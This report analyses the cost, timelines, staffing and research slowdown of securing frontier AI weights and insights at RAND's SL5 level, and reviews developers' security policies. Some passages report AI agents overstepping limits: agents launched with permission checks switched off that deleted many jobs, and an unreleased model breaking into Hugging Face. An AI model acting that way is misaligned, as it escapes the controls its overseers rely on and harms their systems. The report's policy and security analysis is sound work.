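The Carnegie estimate covers delays in permits and grid connections, not security, but a late shielding contractor has much the same financial effect. Carnegie found that how quickly a site starts running affects its returns more than energy prices or tax incentives, which policy debates tend to emphasize.

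Ordering chips later is also risky. IFP, the American think tank that published Nevo's proposal, points out that AI hardware is in short supply and costs far more over its life than the electricity it uses, so its owners need to run it around the clock. A developer that gives up its place in the queue may wait much longer than the security work requires. If it instead takes delivery before the building is finished, it pays the full $0.83 billion a month.

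Because each month of delay costs about $0.8 billion, paying extra to open sooner is often cheaper than waiting. A developer that could open a month earlier by hiring a second construction crew, or by buying shielded racks before settling the final design, would come out ahead if the extra cost were below that amount, even if it later threw some of the racks away.

By the same arithmetic, adding security to a campus that is already running can cost much more than building it in from the start. IAPS considers building it in simpler and more cost-effective, and in some cases the only option. Suppose that the measures cost 10 percent of the price of the $50 billion campus in either case, but that adding them later means closing the site for six months. Building them in would cost $5 billion, while adding them later would cost $10 billion, because the idle chips would lose $5 billion in value.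 That total doesn't include the work of tearing out finished walls and cabling.

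## How many years and how many people would it take?

Each month a large campus sits idle costs about $0.8 billion, so the time needed to reach SL5 matters as much as the construction cost. Published timelines range from 12 months to about five years, mostly because they count from different starting points.

### What the published timelines measure

The longest estimate comes from RAND, which wrote in 2024 that developing and deploying the critical measures against top state attackers "may take significant time (e.g., five years)." The "e.g." suggests that five years is a rough guess. On that estimate, work begun in mid-2024 would finish in mid-2029, but RAND doubted that the work would begin without outside prompting.

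RAND thought a developer could carry out most of its highest-priority recommendations in about a year. These include moving all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems, letting fewer people use them, setting up an insider-threat program and hiring skilled outsiders to try to steal the weights. These steps would still leave a developer well short of SL5.

The SL5 Task Force has one timeline for making SL5 available and another for switching it on. Thiergart and colleagues aim to make SL5 available by 2028 or 2029, roughly three to five years after the task force's founding in March 2025, which is close to RAND's estimate. Once a developer decides to switch SL5 on, doing so should take no more than six months. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a range of three to six months. Both figures assume that the buildings, chips and vetted staff are already in place, so they don't cover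 a developer starting from scratch.

Nevo proposed in 2025 that the White House coordinate a national effort over the following two to three years. Nevo wrote that if national security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the United States would still be years away from being able to do it.

The shortest estimate, 12 months, comes from *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over most AI research during 2027. The 12 months begin at SL3, which Dean expected leading American companies to reach in 2026. In the scenario, China steals the best American model in early 2027, and the US government finds out within a month and then makes security a top priority. Both attackers and defenders have AI systems that are better than people at hacking.

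Dean also defines success differently from RAND. A developer reaches the top level for weights if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping a top state operation from stealing them in under two months. That probability is more demanding than RAND's standard, "could plausibly be claimed to thwart," but the period is much shorter than the several years an OC5 operation can last. Suppose again that the useful part of a 10-terabyte model is one terabyte. With a cap of 1.5 megabits per second, a thief would need two months to copy it out. RAND's SL4 cap is about 12 times tighter.

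Dean supports the forecast with anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops, and describes the results by how strongly the respondents agreed:

- There was strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030.
- Respondents agreed that AI companies would probably need government help to implement SL5.
- There was some consensus that SL5 would take top-priority government assistance and more than six months.
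- On espionage, the answers gave some indication that American projects are more likely than Chinese ones to contain foreign spies, and that a spy among 200 heavily scrutinized employees is plausible.

People who attend AI security workshops may worry about theft more than their colleagues do. The polls also can't settle the disagreement about how long the work would take, since "more than six months" fits both a 12-month sprint and a five-year program.

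A 12-month sprint is most plausible for a developer that keeps its best model on an isolated network of existing chips and uses it only in-house. It is much less plausible if SL5 requires the chip features in the draft standard, because nobody can design and manufacture a new chip that quickly.

### What sets the pace

Developing the security features that current chips lack would take years, but buying existing chips is much quicker. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI estimates that an order for tens of thousands of chips takes roughly half a year. The task force's activation period is equally long, so chips ordered on the day of the decision would arrive as the period ended. A developer that wants to keep the option of SL5 open therefore has to own suitable chips before the decision.

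**Buildings.** The highest level of protection requires isolated facilities with specialized construction. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say this can take years, including accreditation and government coordination. Nevo would first build small pilot sites to test the technology and train staff, and start full-scale construction only after they succeed. Local politics can also delay a site. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a 2026 client alert from the law firm Wiley, states and localities are imposing moratoriums on new data centers.

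**Accreditation.** A company can avoid waiting for a government inspector by certifying its own rooms, as the draft SL5 standard allows. A developer that wants government approval needs settled rules, and those for AI data centers are still new. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes the US government's security catalogs, was taking comments on its draft framework until September 25, 2026. A company that builds before the framework is final may have to rebuild some of its walls.

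**Background investigations.** The US government began its current reform of background investigations in 2018 and spent the first phase reducing a backlog, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025). If a clearance took nine months, for example, it would not be finished within the six-month activation period, so a developer would have to start clearing staff before it knew whether it would need them. Thiergart and colleagues allow provisional access while vetting is under way if other controls make up for the missing checks. That saves time but exposes the weights to the people the company knows least about.

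Money helps with some of this work and does little for the rest.

| Work | What money can speed up | What money can't speed up much |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Buying existing models | Designing new security features and waiting for the next generation |
| Buildings | Extra construction crews, early orders for shielding | Learning from a pilot before building at full scale, lifting a local moratorium |
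| Accreditation | Preparing documents and fixing faults | The government's own review, finishing draft rules |
| Vetting | More investigators | Changing the law on which records a private employer may use |
| Security staff | Higher salaries | Giving new people years of experience against state attackers |

Much of this work can proceed at the same time, so the total time depends on the longest chain of dependent steps. Suppose that a chip redesign takes three years, a pilot and a full building together take two, and vetting takes one. If all three start together, SL5 takes three years, and paying to finish the building six months early doesn't shorten that. If each waits for the one before, SL5 takes six years. RAND therefore advises developers that must move up several security levels in a few years to start the slow measures for the higher levels while still completing the lower ones.

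Changing the law could be the slowest step, because no company controls it. Nevo thinks proper screening of AI staff may need exceptions to employment law, and cites as a precedent the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear plants.

### How many people would keep their access

In the scenario, about 2,000 employees of the leading American company have privileged access to algorithmic insights through 2026. Dean expects that number to fall to about 200 during 2027 and about 100 by the end of that year. An employee has privileged access if they are allowed to see more than a tenth of the most useful 20 kilobytes of sensitive information from the past 30 days. For weights, Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic worked with them in their daily research in late 2024.

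Dean cuts the number of privileged employees partly to get rid of spies. The forecast starts with about 0.5 percent of privileged American employees leaking to the other side, which Dean considers roughly consistent with the Manhattan Project, and the rate peaks at 1 percent in 2026. At that peak rate, there would be 20 spies among 2,000 people, two among 200 and one among 100.

In the forecast, the one remaining Chinese spy loses access in August 2027, when the company cuts the number of people with access from 200 to 100. That may be optimistic. If the company chose whom to keep at random, the spy would have an even chance of staying. But a company would presumably keep its most productive researchers, and a state that had spent years placing an agent would want that agent to be one of them. How much the cut helps therefore depends on the screening that goes with it. Dean does not expect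 the company to protect its algorithmic insights against a top state operation until 2028, after another three to six months of relocating researchers, isolating networks and using AI to watch staff.

The cut also depends on AI doing much of the research. A company can take access away from 1,800 of its 2,000 best-informed employees and keep moving quickly only if AI systems can do their work. Until then, the cut would remove most of its research capacity, so a developer that has to secure its weights sooner can't count on a staff as small as the one in the forecast.

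RAND's limits on access to weights are less drastic than they look beside these numbers. Its SL3 caps of 100 and 50 people apply only to the restricted server and the sealed-off room, so a company could impose them while the rest of its researchers kept working on the model.

### The security staff

Anthropic's security team began in 2022 with two part-time members. One of them, Jeffrey Ladish, left the company that year. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he said the team had since grown to a few dozen people and would soon double. So a well-funded developer can hire dozens of security specialists in two years, but SL5 would need many more, some with much rarer skills.

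In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic expected its own ASL-3 security standard, which doesn't aim to stop a top-priority state operation, to require roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees to work in security and related areas. At a company of 5,000 people, that would be 250 to 500 employees. The 1,000 extra staff assumed earlier for a single SL5 site would be another 20 percent.

Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of the total budget of an AI company or division, but cautioned that the estimate was not well calibrated. For a one-gigawatt site, security accounts for 11 percent of the total in the lower of the two cost cases and 30 percent in the higher one. The guess is therefore not absurd, but near the top of the range.

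From SL4 upward, RAND would require a developer to have a security team with experience of state attackers, the ability to find unknown software flaws itself, and testers who have dealt with intelligence agencies. Most people with this experience gained it in government. A developer can outbid an agency for them, but hiring them away doesn't increase their number, and it may weaken the agencies whose help the developer needs. If several developers tried to reach SL5 at once, they would compete for the same people.

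Reviewing code also takes more labor as AI writes more of it. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief of information security, reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and that its model Claude writes about 80 percent of the code the company merges. Clinton says that security reviews had to grow at the same pace to avoid becoming a bottleneck. If people did all the reviews at the old speed, the company would need about eight times as many reviewers.

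SL5 adds several jobs that an ordinary technology company barely has. It needs more guards than SL4. Under the two-person rule, each shielded room that is open around the clock needs ten people with the highest clearance, five for each of the two posts. Researchers can count toward the pair while they are working, but someone has to cover nights and weekends. Staff with that clearance also have to escort visiting technicians.

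The company would also need investigators. Rescreening 1,000 people at the highest level every 13 months would mean about 920 cases a year, not counting new hires. If an investigator can finish 50 cases a year, which is an assumption, the company would need 18 or 19 investigators for rescreening alone. The insider-threat program also needs lawyers, personnel managers and physical-security staff, who have to agree on when to suspend someone's access.

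The files those investigators collect would also need protection. Ladish recalls that Chinese state hackers stole 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including clearance forms that list debts, relationships and foreign contacts. The task force's private version of that form would likewise help a spy choose whom to blackmail.

The number of people needed to review the incoming data that automated filters flag is harder to estimate. Suppose ten million documents arrive each day and each flagged one takes five minutes to review. A filter that flags one document in 100,000 creates about eight hours of work a day, enough for one reviewer. If it flags one in 1,000, the company needs about 100 reviewers. Better filtering software could therefore greatly reduce the number of reviewers needed.

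### Will SL5 arrive before automated AI research?

The task force designed SL5 mainly for a developer close to automating its own research, so the dates matter most relative to that event. Thiergart and colleagues cite two forecasts in their March 2026 draft. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Anthropic's chief executive has said that AI may be only one or two years from building its next generation without human help, which would be between spring 2027 and spring 2028 if counted from the draft's publication.

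These forecasts come from companies that benefit when investors believe them, and "automated researchers" may be easier to build than a model that builds its successor alone. But Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, so AI already does one large part of the work, and reaching the forecast milestones in 2027 or 2028 doesn't require a sudden change in the trend.

SL5 is targeted for 2028 or 2029, which could be before or after AI research is automated, depending on the forecast. If SL5 became available in January 2028 and automation arrived that December, a developer would have 11 months to spare and could wait until June to start a six-month activation. If automation arrived in spring 2027 and SL5 at the end of 2029, the most valuable weights would lack full protection for more than two and a half years. The SL5 Task Force writes that, on the default path, SL5 will probably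 not be ready before AI research is automated.

A crash program could narrow the gap. If Dean is right about the 12 months, a government that began in December 2026 with a developer already at SL3 would finish around the end of 2027. The program would have to use chips already on the market, so it could deliver an isolated network, a capped connection and a small vetted staff, but not chips that resist an attacker with physical access to them. Guards and the two-person rule would have to make up for that weakness until better chips arrived.

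## How secure are the leading developers now, and why have they not gone further?

A 12-month crash program would work only for a developer that already has about SL3 security. Published policies suggest that the leading companies are near that level at best. Anthropic, which describes its limits most openly, says that no frontier developer can yet stop a determined state.

### What the companies promise now

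Anthropic protects its current models with a set of measures called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) says it aims to be highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal its weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second risk report, explains that "most attackers" includes criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that chain together previously unknown software flaws.

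The commentary lists ten controls on the weights, including two-person approval for access, limits on outgoing data and hourly renewal of privileged logins. Several resemble RAND's SL3 measures. But Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten and did not reveal which, so outsiders can't judge how tight the controls are. Anthropic (2026) also lists on its policy page controls it planned in October 2024, including decoy weight files to catch intruders and sweeps of its offices for listening devices.

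ASL-3 falls short of SL3 on insiders, whom RAND places in the OC3 class. Anthropic originally excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In May 2025 it widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and everyone a state has compromised. The wider exclusion could also matter for outside attacks, because a hacker who takes over an employee's computer may be able to act with that employee's permissions. As written, ASL-3 therefore falls between SL2 and SL3.

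Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reasons for the wider exclusion. For biological and chemical weapons, the company worries most about large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model. It thinks this is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request, than through theft. It also thinks relatively few employees could steal a model. For AI research, it was mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from inside. The reasoning is fairly convincing for weapons, but for AI research it omits the threat of a rival state stealing the model to speed up its own research, which is the main reason for proposing SL5.

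OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026, is vaguer. It describes encryption, approval by several people, detailed logs, limits on how fast staff can query unreleased models, and screening of personnel. It also cites ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 audits, which many ordinary business software companies have. These measures would fit SL2 and parts of SL3, but OpenAI doesn't say what class of attacker they should stop. OpenAI wrote the document to meet baseline legal requirements in California and the European Union, and says its own practices sometimes go further.

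Those practices come under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. The 2025 version included a security standard for High but left the one for Critical to be written later. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached Critical for cyberattacks. It had still not published the security standard for that threshold. Eleven days later it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

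Google DeepMind ties its plans to RAND's levels most directly. In its 2025 framework, it recommended SL2 for some dangerous capabilities, about SL3 for models that can do much of the work of AI research, and about SL4 once AI does that work largely without people. The SL2 recommendation covered models that could substantially help someone cause mass deaths. Nevo objected that SL2 would leave such models open to criminal syndicates and insiders.

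The rest of the industry makes similar promises in general terms. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the independent evaluator METR, found that every policy it studied commits the developer to securing weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves. However, it is hard to hold a company to these commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best-scoring policy on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

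These grades rate companies' documents on risk management as a whole, so a company with excellent security but a vague policy would score badly. The grades also predate Anthropic's largest revision.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

Until February 2026, Anthropic's default was to stop if its safeguards did not keep up with its models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. It also anticipated a future standard, ASL-4, that would protect weights from theft by state-level attackers.

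The February revision split the policy into two parts. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, which for weights means keeping ASL-3 or something stronger. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, which now include security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models can replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. In the same situation, Anthropic also recommends controls that would work against a company's own chief executive. It writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

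*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, summarizes the company's argument that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because Anthropic might otherwise fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, in which case it will match them. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to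 catch up but not necessarily a delay.

Anthropic's old policy also said that if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards." It would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause that applies if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards: "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require." To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival did, announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully add to the risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols."

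OpenAI's clause still makes strong safeguards the default, and the company must justify weakening them. Anthropic's new policy reverses this above ASL-3, where the stronger measures apply only if the company first has evidence about its rivals. The change may make little practical difference, since a company under pressure would probably have used the exit clause in the old policy. But it removed a promise that employees and journalists could have held Anthropic to. Before the revision, Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could lower standards across the industry.

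### Why a company protects its weights too little

A company that loses its weights bears only part of the damage. It may lose customers and part of its lead, but the military and political consequences fall on everyone else. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden backdoor in a model for use in wartime, which doesn't affect the company's profits in peacetime.

Suppose a theft would do $100 billion of damage, $10 billion of it to the company, and $5 billion of security would cut the chance of theft by 30 percentage points. The security would be worth $30 billion to society but only $3 billion to the company, so a company that considered only its own finances wouldn't buy it. These figures are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever the company's share of the damage is small enough.

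Competition further discourages developers from improving security. If security measures slow one American developer and its domestic competitors don't adopt them, those competitors can pull ahead, hire its impatient researchers and win its customers. Nevo calls this a race to the bottom.

The company that slows down may not protect the country much, because a thief can steal a similar model from a competitor. If three developers have equally good models, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of losing its weights, a rival state has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one model. If one developer cuts its own risk to 10 percent, the state's chance falls only to 78 percent. If all three do so, it falls to 27 percent. A developer that acts alone pays the full price of its security for a fairly small reduction in the national risk, which is the best argument for requirements that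 bind every developer.

Companies do sometimes slow down alone, which limits this argument. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, and cut more of its research machines off from the internet. OpenAI says this came at "great cost and delays to frontier research."

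OpenAI was mainly trying to contain its models, although some of the same isolation would also make theft harder. The case differs from weight theft because everybody knew about the break-in and whose model had done it. A state that steals weights will try to keep the theft secret, so the developer may never face the embarrassment that made OpenAI act.

Legal penalties add little incentive to improve security. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. A month's delay to a $50 billion campus costs about 800 times that maximum. The law also gives developers a reason to promise less, since publishing fewer commitments leaves them fewer to violate.

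### The developers' case

The developers' first reason is that their security suits the models they have now. If jailbreaking a dangerous model is easier than stealing it, spending on better filters may prevent more harm than spending on shielded rooms. That was a sound reason to postpone SL4 and SL5 when models could do little research by themselves, but it gets weaker as they improve. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It aims to complete a strong majority of the items in its current program of general security improvements by July 1, 2027.

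According to the commentary on Anthropic's risk report, the company also expects the problem to grow. It is renting and building computing capacity at more sites, some better defended than others. Models are also improving faster than defenses. And as the company blocks other ways of getting an unrestricted model, such as fake customer accounts and distillation, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

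Second, the companies say they can't stop a state by themselves. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's February announcement, reports that the company thought the higher security levels might be impossible to reach alone and cited RAND in support. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, calls for stronger public-private partnerships and better information sharing. Critics largely agree that the companies need help. Nevo thinks nobody is likely to build an SL5 data center without government support.

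This explains the absence of SL5 better than it explains the gaps at lower levels. Companies can carry out most of RAND's one-year priorities, such as monitoring their own staff, without an intelligence agency. The commentary describes a 2026 incident at Anthropic in which an employee, whose AI use the company did not log, gave an AI agent a task on a highly sensitive cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed only because of the deletion, and its after-the-fact monitoring still doesn't cover every employee on such clusters.

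Anthropic has nonetheless gone beyond ASL-3 in its experiments. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, and it postponed a study of them in favor of more immediate improvements. By October it had built prototype environments, run real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, and begun putting some of the necessary controls into production. It plans to run some finished models in isolated environments soon, but it has not announced a date for moving its research onto an isolated network.

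Its third argument is that a careful developer who pauses alone may make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. This depends on Anthropic being more careful than whoever would overtake it, which the company is poorly placed to judge. Any other developer that considers itself more careful could make the same argument.

### Promises that nobody can check

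If each company will tighten its security only when the others do, each needs to know what the others have done. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety policies, argues that a company can't simply demonstrate its security level, even if it wants to, so its competitors will reasonably worry that it is cutting corners. He adds that the companies would need SL5 to get most of the benefit, and that none of them is really planning for it. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he asked OpenAI to name the attackers it does and doesn't expect to withstand, to report security incidents, which it had declined to do in the past, and to set a goal of at least being able to switch on SL5.

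Publishing more detail about a company's defenses would help only up to a point, because it would also help thieves. Anthropic gives this as one reason for its redactions.

Companies' reports on their own progress are also sometimes generous. In Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its past targets, the plan for the isolated-network prototype included matching physical security. In October the company reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal, but acknowledged that it had not focused on physical security. A less open company could have reported the same success without mentioning the omission.

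Outside reviewers could provide some of the missing evidence. Anthropic has committed to giving at least one external reviewer a nearly unredacted risk report if its models cross the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewer must have no financial interest in the company and must publish its findings. Competitors would then learn something about Anthropic, but Anthropic's promise to match its competitors requires strong evidence about all of them, and a single competitor that refuses outside review could keep the promise from taking effect.

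## How much would compartmentalization, vetting and restricted access slow research?

If a developer tightens security before its rivals do, how much ground it loses to them depends mostly on how the new rules change its researchers' daily work.

### Working next to the weights

Suppose a researcher wants to find out why a new model keeps making a certain kind of mistake. In an ordinary lab, she opens an interactive session, runs a short command on the model and uses the result to choose the next one. Thirty such steps might take her an hour.

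Requiring a second person to read every command before it runs also keeps that person from doing other work. The reviewer has to be another skilled researcher, because a guard wouldn't understand the experiment well enough to notice a theft disguised as research.

The rules that Thiergart and colleagues drafted for weight enclaves would slow this kind of work even more, because they ban interactive coding and allow only tested and signed programs. If testing and signing took an hour for each change, the thirty steps would take more than thirty hours. The researcher could instead write one long program that tries many variations at once, but that works well only when she knows what she is looking for.

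Approval queues mainly delay projects in which each step depends on the last. Suppose a project consists of 20 one-day experiments, and the researcher needs each result to plan the next experiment. If she waits a day for approval before each one, the project takes 40 days instead of 20. She can do other work while she waits, so her total output may hardly fall, but an urgent project would still be delayed.

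Limits on outgoing data most affect researchers who study a model's internal workings. They analyze the long list of numbers that each layer produces for each token the model processes. If each list has 10,000 16-bit numbers, one layer produces 20 gigabytes per million tokens, which is 40 percent of the whole site's monthly export allowance under RAND's SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes. The analysis therefore has to happen inside the enclave, where researchers can't use their usual interactive tools.

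An air gap also cuts researchers off from the internet. The company can keep copies of manuals, papers and public software inside, but the copies go out of date, and anything new has to pass through quarantine. A small software package that normally takes a minute to install must be requested, screened and possibly reviewed by a person, and it may depend on a dozen others that need the same treatment.

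To stop state attackers, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would also bar people who work with sensitive insights from using coding assistants that send data to another company. A frontier developer loses less from this ban than a firm that buys its AI elsewhere, because it can run its own models inside its network. But its newest model sits in a weight enclave with capped bandwidth, so people outside the enclave may have to ration their use of it. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that this model could write high-level plans for experiments, which less capable models on the wider network would carry out. That saves bandwidth but leaves the detailed work to weaker models.

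### Protecting ideas disrupts more people than protecting a file

Many employees can work through a secure interface without handling the weights file, and even RAND's SL2 keeps the file on servers, not laptops. Algorithmic insights are harder to keep out of daily work because much of that work consists of discussing and applying them.

RAND published a study of how to protect insights in July 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco and ten remotely, and also held eight interviews. They identified 44 attack vectors, 38 of them from RAND's earlier report on weights, and used the same nine categories as that report. The six new vectors include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing an employee into a revealing conversation, and getting secrets from former employees. The experts thought that some attacks, such as using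 an exposed password, would work even for amateurs. They worried most about human sources, including employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference.

The study defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which correspond to RAND's five classes of attacker. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and adds to the protections for weights. The main principle is compartmentalization. Since a data cap can't stop ideas from leaking, the company limits how many any one person knows, so a spy who gets into one compartment learns only part of what the company knows.

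Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with one request at an imaginary company. The training team has found a recipe that trains models with much less computing power than competitors need. Dr. Chen, on the data team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data. If the company takes no precautions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read.

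| Level | How the company separates knowledge | How Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Only by requiring a company login | She opens the training team's files and reads the whole recipe |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it | Her manager asks the training team's leader, who shares a summary |
| ISL3 | Codenamed compartments with access lists and monitored transfers | A researcher from the training compartment writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a logged channel |
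| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a unique marker in case it leaks |
| ISL5 | Separate facilities, staff and suppliers | Two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it over on removable media under a two-person rule |

At ISL5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe, so her question goes through administrators who have no clearance for technical content. At least three other people spend time on it. If the summary she gets back raises another question, the process starts again. The summary may also be a worse answer, because the people who write it know little about her work and have to guess what would help.

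Some losses from compartmentalization never show up as delays. A researcher may not think to ask about a training recipe she has never heard of, and two teams may spend months on the same dead end without knowing it. If a company divides 1,000 researchers into ten sealed groups of 100, about 90 percent of the possible pairs of researchers can no longer talk to each other. Most of those pairs would never have spoken, but the company can't know in advance which ones would have had something useful to discuss.

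The higher levels also restrict employees' lives outside work. At ISL4, staff with access to the most sensitive insights must report relationships that could expose them to coercion. Staff also need approval for foreign travel and may work remotely only from approved fixed locations. People in high-privilege roles have to take vacations so that their substitutes can notice anything odd. At ISL5, remote work on insights ends, and the company may require some researchers to live on site.

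Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL1 and ISL2 to impose little burden, since they mostly consist of ordinary good practice. Staff begin to notice the constraints at ISL3, though security-conscious companies in fields such as defense contracting already work in a similar way. They expect ISL4 and ISL5 to "fundamentally reshape how organizations operate." One ISL5 rule seems especially hard on AI research because it bars people from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments at a time, and AI researchers often need to combine insights from several areas.

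These judgments come mainly from people who design security rather than people who would have to work under it. RAND lists only one of the 20 participants under AI research and one under AI safety, compared with four each under security engineering and security leadership. The study doesn't rank the measures within each level.

A company can protect its weights more strongly than its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that chooses SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights, which would spare most researchers the formal compartments. But the draft SL5 standard requires anyone who uses its network to work in a shielded room, so even staff who never touch the weights would face most of the restrictions.

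### A smaller pool of researchers

Vetting reduces the number of people a developer can hire, because some candidates will fail it and others will refuse the conditions. In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, employees at the third sensitivity level have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. The fourth level also requires notice of travel, and the fifth adds restrictions on what people may do after they leave. A researcher with several job offers may prefer a company without these conditions.

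Foreign nationals are the hardest case. At ISL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would limit access to people cleared by a single country, with no routine sharing with foreign staff. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen people who aren't American citizens or who work in offices abroad. Just Security explains that export controls may require a company to consider an employee's nationality even for safety work, because testing a model for dangerous chemical or cyber capabilities could reveal controlled information to the tester.

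Just Security opposes barring foreign talent and recommends technology control plans, which companies in other export-controlled industries have used for decades to control what foreign employees can access. Such plans seem workable at SL3 or SL4. At SL5 they conflict with the single-country rule, so a developer would have to choose between losing some of its researchers and accepting a risk that SL5 is supposed to remove.

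### From a slower day to a slower company

If security makes 30 percent of a company's research work take twice as long, a project that used to take 100 hours will take 130, 70 for the unaffected part and 60 for the rest. Staff output therefore falls to 1/1.3, or about 77 percent, of its old level. More generally, if security makes a share *f* of the work take *k* times as long, output falls to 1/(1 + *f*(*k* − 1)) of its old level.

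Progress may fall by less than staff output, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and their experiments compete for a fixed number of chips. A simple assumption is that progress grows with the square root of staff output. If staff output fell to 77 percent of its old level, progress would then fall to about 88 percent of its old rate, and over two years the developer would lose about three months of progress.

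All the inputs in this table are illustrative.

| Case | Share of work affected | How much longer it takes | Staff output | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only, with good interfaces | 5% | Twice as long | 95% | 98% |
| Middle case | 30% | Twice as long | 77% | 88% |
| Most research behind an air gap | 60% | Twice as long | 63% | 79% |
| Air gap and strict compartments | 60% | Three times as long | 45% | 67% |

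The square-root assumption may be wrong. If computing power didn't limit research at all, progress in the middle case would fall to 77 percent of its normal rate. If it limited research much more strongly, so that progress grew with only the fourth root of staff output, progress would fall to 94 percent. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), how much computing power limits frontier research is not publicly known, and studies of automated research disagree about it. The same security rules could therefore slow a developer's research by anywhere from 6 to 23 percent.

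The middle case also assumes that the developer keeps all its researchers and uses all its chips. If vetting removed a fifth of the staff, and those who left were of average ability, progress would fall to 78 percent instead of 88. If the developer kept all its staff but lost the use of a tenth of its chips, progress would fall to 83 percent. The formula leaves out queues that hold up a single urgent project, and ideas missed because the right people never met. But researchers would learn to work around some of the restrictions, so the first few months would probably be the slowest.

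### Why safety research may suffer most

Much AI safety research involves testing the most capable model available. Researchers check whether it deceives people, try training that might stop the deception, and look for ways past the systems that monitor the model. A smaller model may not behave the same way, so they need broad access to the model the company guards most closely. Capabilities researchers also need large experiments eventually, but they can often try an idea on small models first, outside the enclave.

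If security doubles the time needed for 60 percent of safety work but only 30 percent of other research, staff output falls to 63 percent of its previous level in safety and 77 percent elsewhere. The gap in progress could be wider if safety research depends more on people than on chips. If its progress fell in proportion to staff output, safety research would run at 63 percent of its old speed, while the company's other research, under the square-root assumption, would run at 88 percent. A developer could then be building more capable models at nearly the usual pace while understanding much less about how they behave.

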